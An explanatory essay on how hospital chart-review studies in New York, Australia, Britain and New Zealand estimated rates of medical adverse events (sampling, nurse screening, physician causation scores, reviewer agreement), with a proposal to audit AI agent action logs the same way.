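# Counting harm by reviewing records: hospital chart review and the audit of AI agent action logs

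## Why researchers began to count medical injuries from hospital records

Retrospective record review is a way to estimate how often medical care injures patients. Researchers draw a sample of past hospital stays and have nurses, then physicians, read the records for signs that treatment, rather than illness, harmed the patient. The harm rate is the share of stays in which they find such an injury. Researchers developed the method in California in the 1970s, and by the early 2000s groups in New York, Utah and Colorado, Australia, Britain and New Zealand had used versions of it. AI agents also leave written records of their actions, which raises the question of whether expert readers could estimate a harm rate for agents in the same way.

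### Records, reports and lawsuits

A hospital record is the file that staff build up while they treat a patient. It usually holds the doctor's admission assessment, progress notes by doctors and nurses, accounts of operations and other procedures, test results and a discharge summary. Staff don't write these documents for researchers, so a reviewer has to infer an injury from entries such as a fever after an operation, a return to the operating theatre or a sudden transfer to intensive care.

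Researchers turned to hospital records because reporting schemes and lawsuits gave a poor picture of how many patients were injured by their care. In the United States of the 1980s, reporting was largely voluntary, and a doctor who reported an injury had little to gain and risked some damage to their reputation. Insurers kept files on lawsuits, but these covered only cases in which someone had made a claim, and the people who claimed poorly represented the people who had been injured.

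The best evidence on this comes from New York, where researchers matched hospital records to malpractice claims (demands for compensation over substandard care). *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Studdert, Brennan and Thomas, 2000) reports that patients made about 3,600 claims over care in 1984, while the record review pointed to about 27,000 injuries from negligent care that year. The claims were not a fair sample of those injuries, so researchers could not estimate the number of injuries by scaling up the number of claims. In more than half of the claims, the reviewers found neither negligence nor injury, and in another third they found an injury but no negligence. Only about a sixth, or some 600 claims, matched a negligent injury. Studdert and colleagues concede that most studies of insurers' own files suggest a smaller mismatch, but those studies start from the claims and so cannot count injuries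 over which nobody sued.

A random sample of records avoids this problem because the researchers pick the stays before they know whether anything went wrong. An injury has the same chance of entering the sample whether or not the patient complained, the doctor reported it or a lawyer took the case. The sample also supplies the denominator, the number of stays in which an injury could have happened, which incident reports and claims can't provide. This method is expensive because serious injuries are uncommon enough that the sample has to be large, and trained people have to read all of it. Studdert and colleagues put the cost of the New York study, including its work on claims and costs, at about $4.7 million in 2000 dollars.

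### The basic terms

The New York project, known as the Harvard Medical Practice Study, established most of the vocabulary. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) defines an adverse event as an injury that was caused by medical management rather than by the underlying disease, and that prolonged the hospital stay, left the patient with a disability at discharge, or both. Other versions of the definition specify an unintended injury, which excludes harm that a surgeon intends, such as the incision itself. If a patient is admitted with a heart attack and dies of it despite prompt and proper treatment, the death is not an adverse event.

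The definition of an adverse event does not depend on fault. Reviewers judged negligence separately, as care that fell below the standard expected of physicians in their community. Two of the training cases that Brennan and colleagues published show the difference. In one, a patient had a stroke during angiography, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels with injected dye. The patient needed the examination and was not at high risk of a stroke, and the staff carried it out in the standard way. The examination probably caused the stroke, so this was an adverse event without negligence. In the other, a middle-aged man went to his physician with rectal bleeding. The physician made only a limited examination of the bowel, found nothing, and kept reassuring him while the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later, after the man had lost 14 kilograms, a hospital found colon cancer that had spread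 to his liver. The reviewers thought that a proper investigation might have caught the cancer while it was still curable, and they called the case an adverse event due to negligence. An adverse event can therefore result from something a physician failed to do.

Whether an adverse event counts as negligent can depend on what the physician had reason to know. A reaction to a soundly prescribed drug that the patient is taking for the first time is an adverse event, but it is also negligence if the patient had a known sensitivity to the drug. A careless prescription that hurts nobody is not counted. Brennan and colleagues say they measured the consequences of negligence rather than its amount, because records are probably a poor source on careless acts that cause no injury.

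Some later studies assessed preventability instead of negligence. Davis, Lay-Yee and colleagues (2002), in *Adverse events in New Zealand public hospitals I*, define it in terms of an error in management caused by a failure to follow accepted practice, by an individual or by a system. Their example of low preventability is a young man with a broken wrist. Surgeons set the bone with wires and a graft, but it had shifted by the ten-day check and they had to operate again. This was an adverse event because the second operation followed from the treatment, but reviewers saw little that anyone should have done differently. Preventability differs from negligence because it includes failures by a system. If staff order a round-the-clock watch on a patient who may harm himself and nobody provides it, a reviewer can call the resulting injury preventable without finding that any one doctor's care was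 substandard.

The index admission is the hospital stay that the researchers sampled, and every event they count must be tied to it. The injury can happen long before the admission that brings it to light, as it did for the man with colon cancer. In two-stage review, nurses or records analysts first check every sampled record against a fixed list of screening criteria, signs such as an unplanned readmission that may point to an injury. Physicians then read the records that show at least one sign and decide whether an adverse event took place. This saves physicians' time but can miss injuries that left none of the listed signs.

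### Who commissioned the studies

Between 1973 and 1976, the number of claims against American physicians, the sums paid out and the price of malpractice insurance all rose steeply. In response, California's medical and hospital associations jointly commissioned a study of how often hospital patients came to harm. A team of medico-legal experts under Don Harper Mills read nearly 21,000 records from 23 hospitals. According to Studdert and colleagues, they found 970 disabling injuries caused by health care, or about 4.6 per cent of records, and roughly one inpatient in a hundred had an injury that led to permanent or grave disability. (Brennan and colleagues print 870 events in 20,864 records, which would be 4.2 per cent, but they also give the rate as 4.6, so 970 is almost certainly the right count.) The team called these injuries "potentially compensable events", which Brennan and colleagues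 regard as comparable to their own adverse events.

The finding that injuries far outnumbered claims was awkward for the study's sponsors, because many doctors blamed the crisis on lawyers and lawsuits. The associations shelved the study, and apart from a short technical summary it appeared only as an in-house document. In the early 1980s Patricia Danzon, an economist at the research institute RAND, compared its results with insurers' figures and estimated that there were about ten hospital injuries for every claim. She could not tell whether the patients who filed claims were the ones whom care had injured, because nothing linked individual patients across the two sets of data.

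That was one of the gaps the Harvard study set out to fill. A second surge of claims had begun in the mid-1980s when Howard Hiatt, a former dean of the Harvard School of Public Health, assembled a group to examine malpractice litigation in a single state, New York. They wanted to know how often hospital care injured patients, how often negligence was the cause, how the injuries matched up with lawsuits, and what the injuries cost. The state's Department of Health and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, paid for the work. The legal purpose shaped the study's design. Brennan and colleagues write that they took the concepts of adverse event and negligence directly from tort law, the part of civil law under which an injured person can sue for damages, so reviewers were in effect asking of each record a question that a court might ask.

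The Utah and Colorado study ran from 1995 to 1998 on a grant from the same foundation. Its first aim was to check the New York results, because critics doubted the reviewers' consistency and New York had unusually many lawyers and lawsuits. Its second was to work out whether the two states could afford no-fault insurance, under which patients are compensated for injuries from medical care without having to prove negligence. The cost of such a scheme depends on every injury that qualifies, so a count of negligent injuries alone is little use for estimating it. According to Studdert and colleagues, the New York results had already convinced the investigators that no-fault was the better system, and they helped draft legislation for it. By the spring of 1998 political interest had faded, and neither state made the change.

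Australia's study also had a legal origin. In April 1991 the Commonwealth Government set up the Review of Professional Indemnity Arrangements for Health Care Professionals to examine how doctors and others insured themselves against claims. The Review had almost no information on how often care went wrong, so it commissioned a study to find out. The study's focus shifted from insurance to quality of care after a trial in three hospitals in 1992. The trial's organisers concluded that the Harvard method would work in Australia but would be most useful there for improving care. They recommended that reviewers grade preventability instead of negligence, partly so that doctors would not oppose the study.

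Vincent, Neale and Woloshynowych (2001) wanted mainly to see whether record review was feasible in Britain, where nobody had yet tried it. For *Adverse events in British hospitals*, they reviewed 1,014 records from two acute hospitals in the London area and found adverse events in 10.8 per cent of patients. They present the study as a pilot and say that the specialties they covered may have had higher rates than others. They argued for a national study with at least 20 hospitals and 500 records from each.

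New Zealand carried out a national survey, although the malpractice crisis that drove the American work had no real counterpart there. The country had legislated in 1972 to replace lawsuits over accidental injury with no-fault compensation. Davis and colleagues note that the lack of figures on adverse events had become an obstacle to proposals for regulating safety, and the Health Research Council of New Zealand funded their survey. They found that 12.9 per cent of admissions were associated with adverse events.

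Reviewers using closely similar forms found adverse events in 3.7 per cent of admissions in New York and 16.6 per cent in Australia. Australian hospitals are unlikely to have been more than four times as dangerous. Studdert and colleagues acknowledge that the gap raised concerns about every study that used the Harvard method. Davis and colleagues, drawing on a published comparison of the two countries, attribute the gap mainly to the studies' purposes, which were medico-legal in New York and concerned with quality in Australia, and less to slight differences in method. Given where the Australian money came from, "purpose" here has to mean what the investigators were trying to find out, rather than why a government first paid them.

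### Agents, sessions and action logs

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions with tools, such as running code, changing files or sending messages. Suppose a shop asks an agent to clear a backlog of refund requests. For each request, the agent looks up the order, pays or refuses the refund, and writes to the customer, so the whole backlog may take hundreds of steps. A session is one agent's work on one assignment, from start to stop. The software that runs the agent can keep an action log, which records in order the agent's instructions, its messages, each tool call (the model's request that a tool do something) and each tool output. An audit modelled on the hospital studies would sample sessions instead of admissions, and reviewers would read the action log instead of the patient's chart.

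A harm rate is useful for agents for much the same reason as it was in medicine. If the refund agent pays the wrong people, the shop finds out when a customer complains or an employee happens to notice, and hospitals found these ways of learning about harm very unreliable. Ten known incidents might come from a thousand sessions or from ten million. Without the number of sessions, the shop cannot tell whether a new version of the model is safer than the old one, and an insurer has little basis for setting a premium. We can provisionally call what we count an agent harm event, meaning actual harm to a person, an organisation or property that an agent's actions or omissions caused. A reckless command that damaged nothing would not count, just as the New York reviewers did not count a careless prescription that hurt nobody.

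## Drawing the sample and screening the records

The large chart review studies sampled hospitals first and then sampled records within each hospital. Paper records stay in the hospital that made them, so reviewers have to travel there, obtain permission and wait for clerks to find the files. Drawing records from every hospital in a country would mean repeating this at each one.

### Choosing hospitals and records

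In New York, Brennan and colleagues drew 31,429 records from 51 randomly chosen hospitals to represent the 2,671,863 nonpsychiatric patients whom the state's nonfederal acute hospitals discharged in 1984.

The Australian investigators sorted hospitals into six groups, or strata, ranging from large teaching hospitals to private ones, and drew from each group in proportion to its share of admissions. Stratifying prevents the sample from missing a whole group, such as rural hospitals, by chance. For practical reasons they kept to two states, New South Wales and South Australia, and they left out hospitals with fewer than 3,000 eligible admissions a year. Of the 31 hospitals selected, one teaching hospital declined and two kept their records on microfiche, which didn't suit the review, so 28 took part.

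Davis, Briant and colleagues (2021), in *New Zealand Quality of Healthcare Study*, describe how they drew a national sample. New Zealand had 20 public general hospitals with more than 100 beds. The researchers took all six of the large hospitals that provide the most specialised care, four of the seven middle-sized ones and three of the seven smaller ones. In the last two groups, larger hospitals were more likely to be chosen. At each hospital, the researchers divided the number of eligible admissions by 575 and took admissions at that interval, starting from a random point. In a hospital with 23,000 eligible admissions, they would take every fortieth. The lists were in order of admission date, so the sample was spread over the whole year.

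The New Zealand researchers left out day patients because adverse events were very unlikely in day cases, and a day patient who was seriously harmed would need a full admission, which would be on the list. They left out psychiatric patients because the review forms were not designed for psychiatric care.

The British pilot sampled much more narrowly. Vincent and colleagues drew 500 records at random from one London hospital and 514 from another, all from two months of 1998 and from four specialties: general medicine, general surgery, orthopaedics and obstetrics. They found adverse events in 4.0 per cent of obstetric patients and 14.1 per cent of general surgical patients, so their overall figure of 10.8 per cent depends heavily on how many records came from each specialty. They acknowledge that they cannot extrapolate with any precision, but estimate that about 5 per cent of the 8.5 million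 yearly admissions in England and Wales involve a preventable adverse event. Two hospitals are a weak basis for that estimate, and reviewing more records from the same two would not have strengthened it much.

### Why clustering widens the error

Two records from the same hospital tend to be somewhat alike, because the same surgeons, wards and habits of note-taking lie behind both. The five-hundredth record from one hospital therefore adds less information than a first record from a hospital that nobody has visited yet. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, which is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate (the square of its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance puts into it). If every hospital supplies the same number of records, the design effect is approximately

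1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of records per hospital and ρ is the correlation between two records from the same hospital. If records from one hospital are no more alike than any others, ρ is 0 and clustering costs nothing.

In Australia, standard errors that ignored the clustering were usually about half as large as those that allowed for it. Doubling the standard error quadruples the variance, so the design effect was about 4. With about 506 records per hospital, a ρ of only 0.006 is enough to produce a design effect of that size. The 14,179 Australian records therefore gave about as much precision as 3,500 records drawn independently from across the country. Treating the records as independent would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 16.0 to 17.2 per cent for the Australian rate, whereas the investigators published an interval of 15.2 to 17.9 per cent.

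This is a strong reason for anyone planning a review to spend money on more sites rather than more records per site. At the same ρ, doubling the number of records from each Australian hospital would have raised the effective sample from about 3,500 to about 4,000, while doubling the number of hospitals would have raised it to about 7,000.

The precision lost by drawing records from a sample of hospitals is hard to predict. In New Zealand the published confidence interval is less than a fifth wider than it would be if the records were independent, perhaps because the sample included 13 of the 20 eligible hospitals. The Australian researchers planned their sample assuming that 3.5 per cent of admissions would involve an adverse event, close to the New York rate. They expected a standard error of 0.17 percentage points from 30 hospitals with 500 records each. The rate they found was almost five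 times what they had assumed, and its standard error was about 0.7 points.

### Turning a sample into a total

The New York researchers wanted to estimate the number of injuries in the whole state as well as the rate, so they weighted each record by the number of discharges it represented. For example, if a hospital had a one in four chance of selection and the researchers then drew one in 20 of its records, each record had a one in 80 chance of entering the sample. A sampled record would therefore represent 80 discharges, and an adverse event in it would add 80 to the state total.

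The average New York record represented about 85 discharges. Brennan and colleagues counted 1,133 adverse events that met their rules on timing. Weighting each record by the number of discharges it represented gave an estimate of 98,609 events for the state. Dividing that by the state's 2,671,863 discharges gives the published rate of 3.7 per cent. The unweighted rate would have been 3.8 per cent, so the weights made little difference to the rate, though the state total depends on them.

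Weighting made little difference elsewhere too. Davis and colleagues report 12.9 per cent without the adjustment for sample design and 13.1 per cent with it. Weighting lowered the Australian figure from 16.6 to 16.3 per cent, and a separate correction for the mix of diagnoses in the sample lowered it to 15.8. These adjustments are far too small to explain the gap between Australia and New York. Weights matter more when researchers deliberately draw extra records from places where they expect more injuries, because an unweighted average would then overstate the rate.

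### Records that nobody could find

Some records in a sample never reach a reviewer. In New York, 1,234 of the 31,429 records went unscreened at first, and another 74 screened positive but never got a physician's review. The Australian study lost 445 of 14,655 records, or 3 per cent. In New Zealand, researchers drew 7,475 records and could not screen 744 of them, or 10 per cent, for reasons including missing files, sampling mistakes and patients who were in hospital at the time. After removing double admissions, they had 6,579 left.

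These losses could bias the rate if files tend to be missing because something went wrong, such as when a lawyer has the file or the patient is back on a ward with a complication. The Australian investigators recorded a reason for each of the 445 records they did not screen. They presumed that 38 per cent were misfiled, and 35 per cent were duplicates, picked twice because the patient had several admissions. A further 5 per cent were unavailable because the patient was in hospital, and 4 per cent were at a court, generally for a claim unrelated to medical care. So about 40 of the 14,655 records were missing for reasons that might bias the rate.

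To test the effect of missing records, Brennan and colleagues returned to six hospitals several months after the first review to look for 326 of them. They found 154 and reviewed these in the usual way. The rate of adverse events among these was 2.5 per cent, below the 3.7 per cent for the state, and the researchers took this as reassurance.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because 2.5 per cent of 154 records is about four adverse events, and the statewide rate would predict five or six. A count that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to about 6 per cent. The 172 records that stayed missing might also differ from those that were found. But only 4 per cent of the New York sample went unscreened, which limits how far the overall rate could be off. If those records had contained adverse events at twice the statewide rate, the overall figure would have risen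 only from 3.7 to about 3.9 per cent.

Incomplete records were a bigger problem in Australia, where 53 per cent lacked at least one required component, such as a discharge summary or the doctors' progress notes. Reviewers found adverse events in 18.4 per cent of admissions with complete records, and the figure fell steadily to 11.5 per cent where four components were missing. The investigators checked that differences between types of hospital did not explain the pattern, and concluded that reviewers are less likely to detect an injury when part of the record is missing. That is the most natural explanation, although staff may also keep the most careful files for patients with long and complicated stays.

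### The people who screened

The screeners were mostly nurses. The New York study used trained nurses and medical-records analysts. The Australian study employed nine registered nurses, each with at least five years of clinical experience, and gave them a two-week course and a manual. Each nurse screened between 636 and 2,683 records. A team of nurses and doctors spent two to four weeks at each hospital, and a senior nurse ran the process.

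The British screeners were four part-time research nurses, with an experienced nurse as project manager. They practised on sets of notes under supervision until the team judged that they knew the process thoroughly, rather than taking a course of fixed length. In New Zealand, as Davis and colleagues describe, four registered nurses took an intensive training course and then worked for about three weeks at each hospital between July 1999 and May 2000.

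Screeners did not have to decide whether care had injured the patient, only whether the record met any of the criteria.

### The 18 criteria

The Australian, British and New Zealand reviewers all used 18 criteria on forms derived from the American work. The table gives the Australian results. The odds of an adverse event are the number of records with one divided by the number without. The odds ratio is the odds in records that met the criterion divided by the odds in records that did not. A ratio of 1 would mean that the criterion did not help to identify records with adverse events.

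| Screening criterion | Share of records that met it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned return to the operating theatre | 1.3% | 14.5 |
| Unplanned removal, injury or repair of an organ during surgery | 1.3% | 7.8 |
| Infection acquired in hospital | 5.5% | 7.6 |
| Unplanned admission before the index admission | 23.5% | 7.2 |
| Unplanned transfer to another acute hospital | 0.5% | 6.3 |
| Other complication, such as a heart attack, stroke or clot in the lung | 6.4% | 5.8 |
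| Unexpected death | 1.0% | 5.3 |
| Injury to the patient in hospital | 3.0% | 5.1 |
| New loss of neurological function | 1.2% | 5.1 |
| Inappropriate discharge home | 0.9% | 5.1 |
| Unplanned readmission after the index admission | 14.1% | 4.8 |
| Adverse drug reaction | 2.8% | 4.7 |
| Correspondence or notes that point to a lawsuit | 0.1% | 3.9 |
| Any other undesirable outcome | 6.5% | 3.8 |
| Cardiac or respiratory arrest, or a newborn in poor condition | 0.7% | 2.8 |
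| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 3.1% | 2.4 |
| Dissatisfaction with care noted in the record | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| Injury related to abortion or delivery | 3.9% | 1.3 |

An unplanned return to the operating theatre is the strongest sign of an adverse event, because surgeons rarely reopen a patient unless something has gone wrong with the first operation. About three in four of these records contained an adverse event, a figure calculated from the odds ratio. A transfer to intensive care is much weaker evidence, presumably because very ill patients often get worse from the illness itself.

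Among maternity patients alone, the criterion for injuries in abortion or delivery would probably separate the injured from the uninjured much better than its low ratio of 1.3 suggests. The ratio compares these records with those of all other patients, including elderly surgical patients with high rates of injury. Only 7.2 per cent of Australian admissions for pregnancy and childbirth involved an adverse event.

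The Australians also tested all 18 criteria together in a regression, a statistical model that estimates what each criterion adds to the others. Five made no clear contribution: transfer to intensive care, new neurological loss, arrest or a newborn in poor condition, dissatisfaction, and signs of a lawsuit. Dropping these five could still cause screeners to miss records, because over half of the records that screened positive met just one criterion, and that one might be a note of dissatisfaction. The last criterion, "any other undesirable outcome", is meant to catch injuries that nobody thought to list, but it leaves the most to the screener's discretion.

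### What a broad screen costs

The share of records sent on to doctors varied widely, even though the forms were similar. For a pilot in New Zealand, Davis, Lay-Yee and colleagues (2001), in *Adverse Events Regional Feasibility Study*, drew 1,575 admissions from three Auckland hospitals and screened 1,326, of which 515 met at least one criterion. For the national survey that followed, Davis, Lay-Yee and colleagues (2003), in *Acknowledgement of "no fault" medical injury*, report that doctors reviewed 4,119 records.

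| Study | Records screened | Reviewed by doctors | Records with an adverse event | Records reviewed by doctors per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 30,195 | 7,743 (26%) | 1,278 | 6.1 |
| Australia | 14,179 | 6,200 (44%) | 2,353 | 2.6 |
| Britain, pilot | 1,014 | 405 (40%) | 110 | 3.7 |
| New Zealand, pilot | 1,326 | 515 (39%) | 142 | 3.6 |
| New Zealand, national | 6,579 | 4,119 (63%) | 850 | 4.8 |

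In New York, 7,817 records screened positive, slightly more than physicians reviewed. The 63 per cent for the New Zealand survey is hard to reconcile with the 39 per cent in its pilot. Davis and colleagues do not explicitly say that all 4,119 records had met a criterion, so some may have gone to the doctors for another reason. If all of them did meet one, the nurses in the national survey must have applied the criteria far more generously than those in the pilot, or screened records in which the signs were much more common.

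A broad screen takes a lot of doctors' time. In Australia, two doctors independently reviewed each record that screened positive, and a third joined them when they disagreed, so the 6,200 records required more than 14,000 reviews. If the nurses had flagged 26 per cent of records, as in New York, they would have sent the doctors only about 3,700 and saved about 5,000 reviews. Without a screen, having two doctors review every record would have required over 28,000 reviews, not counting those needed to settle disagreements.

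A narrow screen misses injuries. If the Australian study had used unplanned return to theatre as its only criterion, the doctors would have received about 184 records and found an adverse event in most of them, but these would have been only about 6 per cent of the events in the study. The broadest criterion, an unplanned admission before the index admission, applied to almost a quarter of all records. Most of those contained no adverse event, but the rest accounted for a large share of the study's total, because about half of all its adverse events had happened before the index admission and had helped to cause it.

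The share of records that passes the screen also affects the final rate. The Australian nurses passed on 1.7 times as large a share of records as the New York nurses, and the doctors then found an adverse event 2.3 times as often in those records. Together, these differences made the Australian rate about four times the New York rate. A comparison of two harm rates therefore has to begin with the screening, although the screening figures alone cannot show whether one group of nurses was too strict or the other too generous.

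### Checking the screen

Brennan and colleagues report that their screening had a sensitivity of 89 per cent. To measure this, a supervisor rescreened 1 per cent of all records, about 300, on a blank form. The researchers treated the supervisor's answers as correct, so sensitivity here is the share of the supervisor's positive records that the first screener had also marked positive. If about a quarter of the 300 were positive, as in the study as a whole, the 89 per cent is based on fewer than 100 records.

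This check measures how well the screeners applied the list, not how good the list was. If a patient's injury matches none of the criteria, the screener marks the record negative, the supervisor agrees, and the check counts this as a success. The 89 per cent figure also doesn't mean that the study missed 11 per cent of its adverse events, because the records that screeners overlooked may have had fewer or fainter signs than the rest, and if so they probably contained fewer injuries.

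The Australian figure of 97.6 per cent instead comes from checking the screen against a doctor's reading of the whole record, which can reveal an injury that the criteria missed. In the first two hospitals, a doctor carried out the full second-stage review on 413 records that the nurses had marked negative, and found three adverse events. At the same rate, all 7,979 negative records would contain 58 missed events. The study found 2,353 events, which is 97.6 per cent of the estimated total of 2,411.

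This makes it the better test of the two, but it depends on three events in two of the 28 hospitals. If the doctor had found six, the estimate would have been 95.3 per cent. The check itself may well have missed some injuries, because only one doctor reviewed each negative record, whereas at least two reviewed each positive one. When the first two doctors disagreed about whether a positive record showed an adverse event, the final verdict was that it did in 66 per cent of cases. A doctor working alone could evidently overlook an event that a second doctor would have caught.

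The specificity of 67.3 per cent comes from the same calculation. Based on the doctors' verdicts and the estimate of missed events, 11,768 Australian records contained no adverse event, and the nurses had correctly screened out 7,921 of them. The other 3,847 went to doctors, who found no adverse event. That number of extra reviews is reasonable given the aim of the first stage. At the estimated rate of missed events, doctors would have had to review about 138 of the records the nurses had screened out to find one more adverse event, compared with fewer than three of the records the nurses had passed on to them.

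In another Australian check, two nurses independently screened the same 2,574 records. They agreed on whether a record met any criterion in 84 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.67. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.) Agreement was good, with kappa above 0.60, on criteria that a nurse can mostly look up, such as a return to theatre or a readmission. Kappa was only 0.16 to 0.45 for several criteria that need more interpretation, including inappropriate discharge, dissatisfaction and the catch-all. Agreement doesn't show that the nurses screened the records correctly, because both could make the same mistake.

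The Australian doctors also confirmed the nurses' criteria in 98.7 per cent of the positive records, but that figure deserves little weight because they had the nurse's completed form in front of them. New Zealand's results suggest how much seeing the form can raise agreement. Doctors there agreed with the nurses about the criteria in 95.5 per cent of records, but when an expert reviewer independently repeated the process on about one record in ten, agreement with the nurses was only 70.7 per cent, with a kappa of 0.42. Part of the gap may arise because the doctors saw mainly records that the nurses had passed on. In the British pilot, Vincent and colleagues had each record reviewed only once, apart from difficult points that assessors discussed together, so they could not estimate how many injuries their nurses had missed.

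## Judging whether care caused the harm

The investigators trained the second-stage doctors and gave them definitions and a fixed order of questions, but no rule for deciding a case. Researchers call this structured implicit review, meaning an expert's opinion formed under guidelines.

In New York, almost all the reviewers were certified specialists in internal medicine or surgery, and they could consult other specialists in the state. The Australian study used 21 specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, who took a two-day course and could ask a panel of 22 other doctors for advice. Five of the 21 reviewed 62 per cent of the records, so the Australian rate depended heavily on how those five judged cases.

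### From an injury to a verdict

An Australian reviewer first decided whether the patient had suffered an unintended injury or complication, and then whether it had disabled or killed the patient or prolonged the hospital stay. If either answer was no, the review ended. Otherwise the reviewer judged how far care, rather than the disease, was responsible. Of the 6,200 records that doctors reviewed, 4,035 showed an injury, and in 3,471 of these the injury had led to disability or a longer stay. In 2,353 the reviewers also found that care was the cause. They therefore excluded 1,118 cases because they did not find that care was the cause, about twice as many as the 564 they excluded because the injury had not led to disability or a longer stay.

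In one example the investigators published, an elderly man broke his hip in a fall, and surgeons repaired it early and without complications. Three days later he had a major bleed in the upper digestive tract and died. He had no history of such bleeding, staff had no reason to expect it, and they appeared to have recognised it promptly. The reviewers judged that care had not caused the bleed, so it was not an adverse event.

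The other patient had a severe impairment of the nervous system and was in hospital for assessment and rehabilitation. A bladder catheter led to urinary infections that staff had to treat repeatedly. Although care had caused these infections, they were not an adverse event either, because they left no disability and did not prolong the stay. The same infection could have counted in a patient who was otherwise ready to go home, because it would have prolonged the stay.

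Causation is harder to judge when the injury came from something staff failed to do. A 55-year-old man came into hospital with chest pain, and an X-ray showed a six-centimetre mass in his lung. An X-ray three years earlier had shown a lesion there, and an outpatient note mentioned it, but nobody arranged follow-up. The mass was a cancer that had spread to his brain, and he died eight months later. The reviewers called this a highly preventable adverse event. They had to compare what happened to him with what would probably have happened if someone had acted on the first X-ray, which they could only estimate from general medical knowledge.

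### The causation scale

Reviewers recorded their confidence that care had caused the injury as a causation score from 1 to 6. The wording varied little between studies.

| Score | Evidence that care, rather than disease, caused the injury |
|---|---|
| 1 | Virtually none |
| 2 | Slight to modest |
| 3 | Not quite even odds, but a close call |
| 4 | Slightly better than even odds, but a close call |
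| 5 | Moderate to strong |
| 6 | Virtually certain |

Most studies count an injury as an adverse event if it scores 4 or above, meaning that care more likely than not caused it. In New York, Brennan and colleagues required an average score of at least 4. Courts apply the same "more likely than not" standard in most civil lawsuits, which suited a study that had taken its concepts from tort law. Neale and Woloshynowych, in *Retrospective case record review*, point out that this standard leaves a lot of room for dispute.

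The cutoff for an adverse event falls between 3 and 4, two scores that both mean "close call". If one doctor gives a 3 and another gives a 4, they almost agree, but only the second has found an adverse event. Scores of 4 and 6 count as agreement, although one doctor is barely persuaded and the other is nearly certain. Some of the disagreement between reviewers therefore comes from small differences of opinion near the cutoff.

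A cutoff at even odds can also give the wrong total, even if every doctor judges the odds perfectly. Suppose that 100 patients each have an injury, and each injury has a 40 per cent chance of having come from care. About 40 of the injuries came from care, but a careful reviewer would give each one a 3, and the study would count none. If the odds were 60 per cent, the study would count all 100 when only about 60 came from care. The total is right only if the number of injuries missed below the cutoff roughly equals the number wrongly counted above it.

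The New York and Australian reviewers went on to the remaining questions whenever the score was above 1, even if it was below 4. This practice is worth copying because it lets investigators recalculate the rate later with a stricter or looser cut. The Utah and Colorado investigators did so and found that their rates varied substantially with the level of confidence they required. Differences in this threshold and in the number of reviewers explain part of the gap in rates between countries.

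### Severity and fault

Next the reviewers estimated how badly the injury had disabled the patient. In New York, 56.8 per cent of adverse events caused minor impairment, with full recovery within a month, 2.6 per cent caused permanent total disability, and 13.6 per cent led to death. For 6.6 per cent, the reviewers could not reasonably judge the disability. They had only the hospital record, which sometimes described later admissions but did not cover every patient's recovery.

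Brennan and colleagues describe a comatose patient with advanced lung cancer, already on a ventilator, whose lung collapsed because of an injury during the insertion of a catheter into a large vein. A reviewer would attribute the death to the injury, even though the patient might have lived only hours or days longer without it. The investigators did not ask reviewers to estimate how much life each patient had lost. They warn that deaths attributed to such injuries are not comparable in economic terms with deaths in car accidents, whose victims are generally younger and healthier.

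Reviewers then judged negligence in New York and preventability in Australia, again on a six-point scale. The Australians treated scores of 4 to 6 as high preventability and put 51 per cent of adverse events in that group. One injury that scored 1, for no preventability, was a 50-year-old woman's severe allergic reaction to the dye during angiography. Her heart stopped, staff revived her, and she stayed in hospital ten days longer. The reviewers looked for evidence of an earlier reaction to the dye and found none.

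In one case rated highly preventable, a 67-year-old woman died suddenly ten days after gallbladder surgery, and the autopsy found a large blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Her record showed no measures to prevent clots, but this does not prove that staff took none, because they may have given the treatment and failed to write it down. In 24 cases, by contrast, the Australian reviewers strongly suspected an adverse event but could not find enough in the record to confirm it.

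The New York reviewers attributed 22 per cent of the adverse events with the shortest-lived effects to negligence, but 51 per cent of those that led to death. Worse care may cause worse injuries, but hindsight bias could also have made reviewers judge the fatal cases more harshly. Neale and Woloshynowych describe this bias as a tendency to see causation once the outcome is known.

### Settling disagreements

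Two physicians in New York reviewed each record independently. If they disagreed about whether it contained an adverse event, one of six supervising physicians from Boston reviewed it independently and resolved the disagreement. In Australia, two doctors who disagreed reviewed the record again together, presented their forms to a third doctor and reached a consensus. Discussion lets one doctor point out a fact that the other has missed, but it also lets a senior or forceful colleague prevail, which is less likely when the third doctor works alone.

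In Utah and Colorado, only one physician reviewed each record, much as in the British pilot. One review costs about half as much as two, but it does not make the physicians more consistent, and the investigators cannot tell which judgments a second physician would have disputed.

The Australian count of adverse events depended heavily on the rule for resolving disagreements between reviewers. In 1,375 records, the first two doctors disagreed about whether an adverse event had occurred. Some of these disagreements came from simple mistakes, such as missing a document or considering a different injury from the one the colleague had in mind. After discussion with a third doctor, 906 of the 1,375 counted as adverse events, making up 39 per cent of the study's total of 2,353.

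If the investigators had required both doctors to find an adverse event independently, they would have counted 1,447 cases, or 10.2 per cent of admissions. If they had accepted one doctor's finding, they would have counted 2,822, or 19.9 per cent. The published rate was 16.6 per cent. The highest of these rates is almost twice the lowest, although the doctors, the records and the first opinions were the same for all three.

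The Utah and Colorado investigators tested the same effect with three independent reviews of 500 records. According to California Healthline's *New Study Questions Results of 1999 Institute of Medicine Report*, the count fell when the investigators used three reviewers instead of one and required high confidence. They concluded that yearly deaths from medical error in the United States could be anywhere from 50 per cent below to 30 per cent above the 1999 estimate by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body that had relied on record reviews.

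### Agreement beyond chance

Brennan and colleagues tested their physicians' consistency by having a second team repeat the review of every record that had screened positive at two hospitals. The table compares the verdicts of the two teams, called A and B, on these 318 records.

| | B: no adverse event | B: adverse event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no adverse event | 249 | 21 | 270 |
| A: adverse event | 13 | 35 | 48 |
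| Total | 262 | 56 | 318 |

The teams gave the same verdict on 284 records (249 + 35), or 89 per cent. They would have agreed on many of these by chance, because both usually found no adverse event (team A in 84.9 per cent of records, team B in 82.4 per cent). If their verdicts had been unrelated, both teams would have found no adverse event in 70.0 per cent of records (0.849 × 0.824), and both would have found one in 2.7 per cent (0.151 × 0.176). They would therefore have agreed on about 73 per cent of records by chance.

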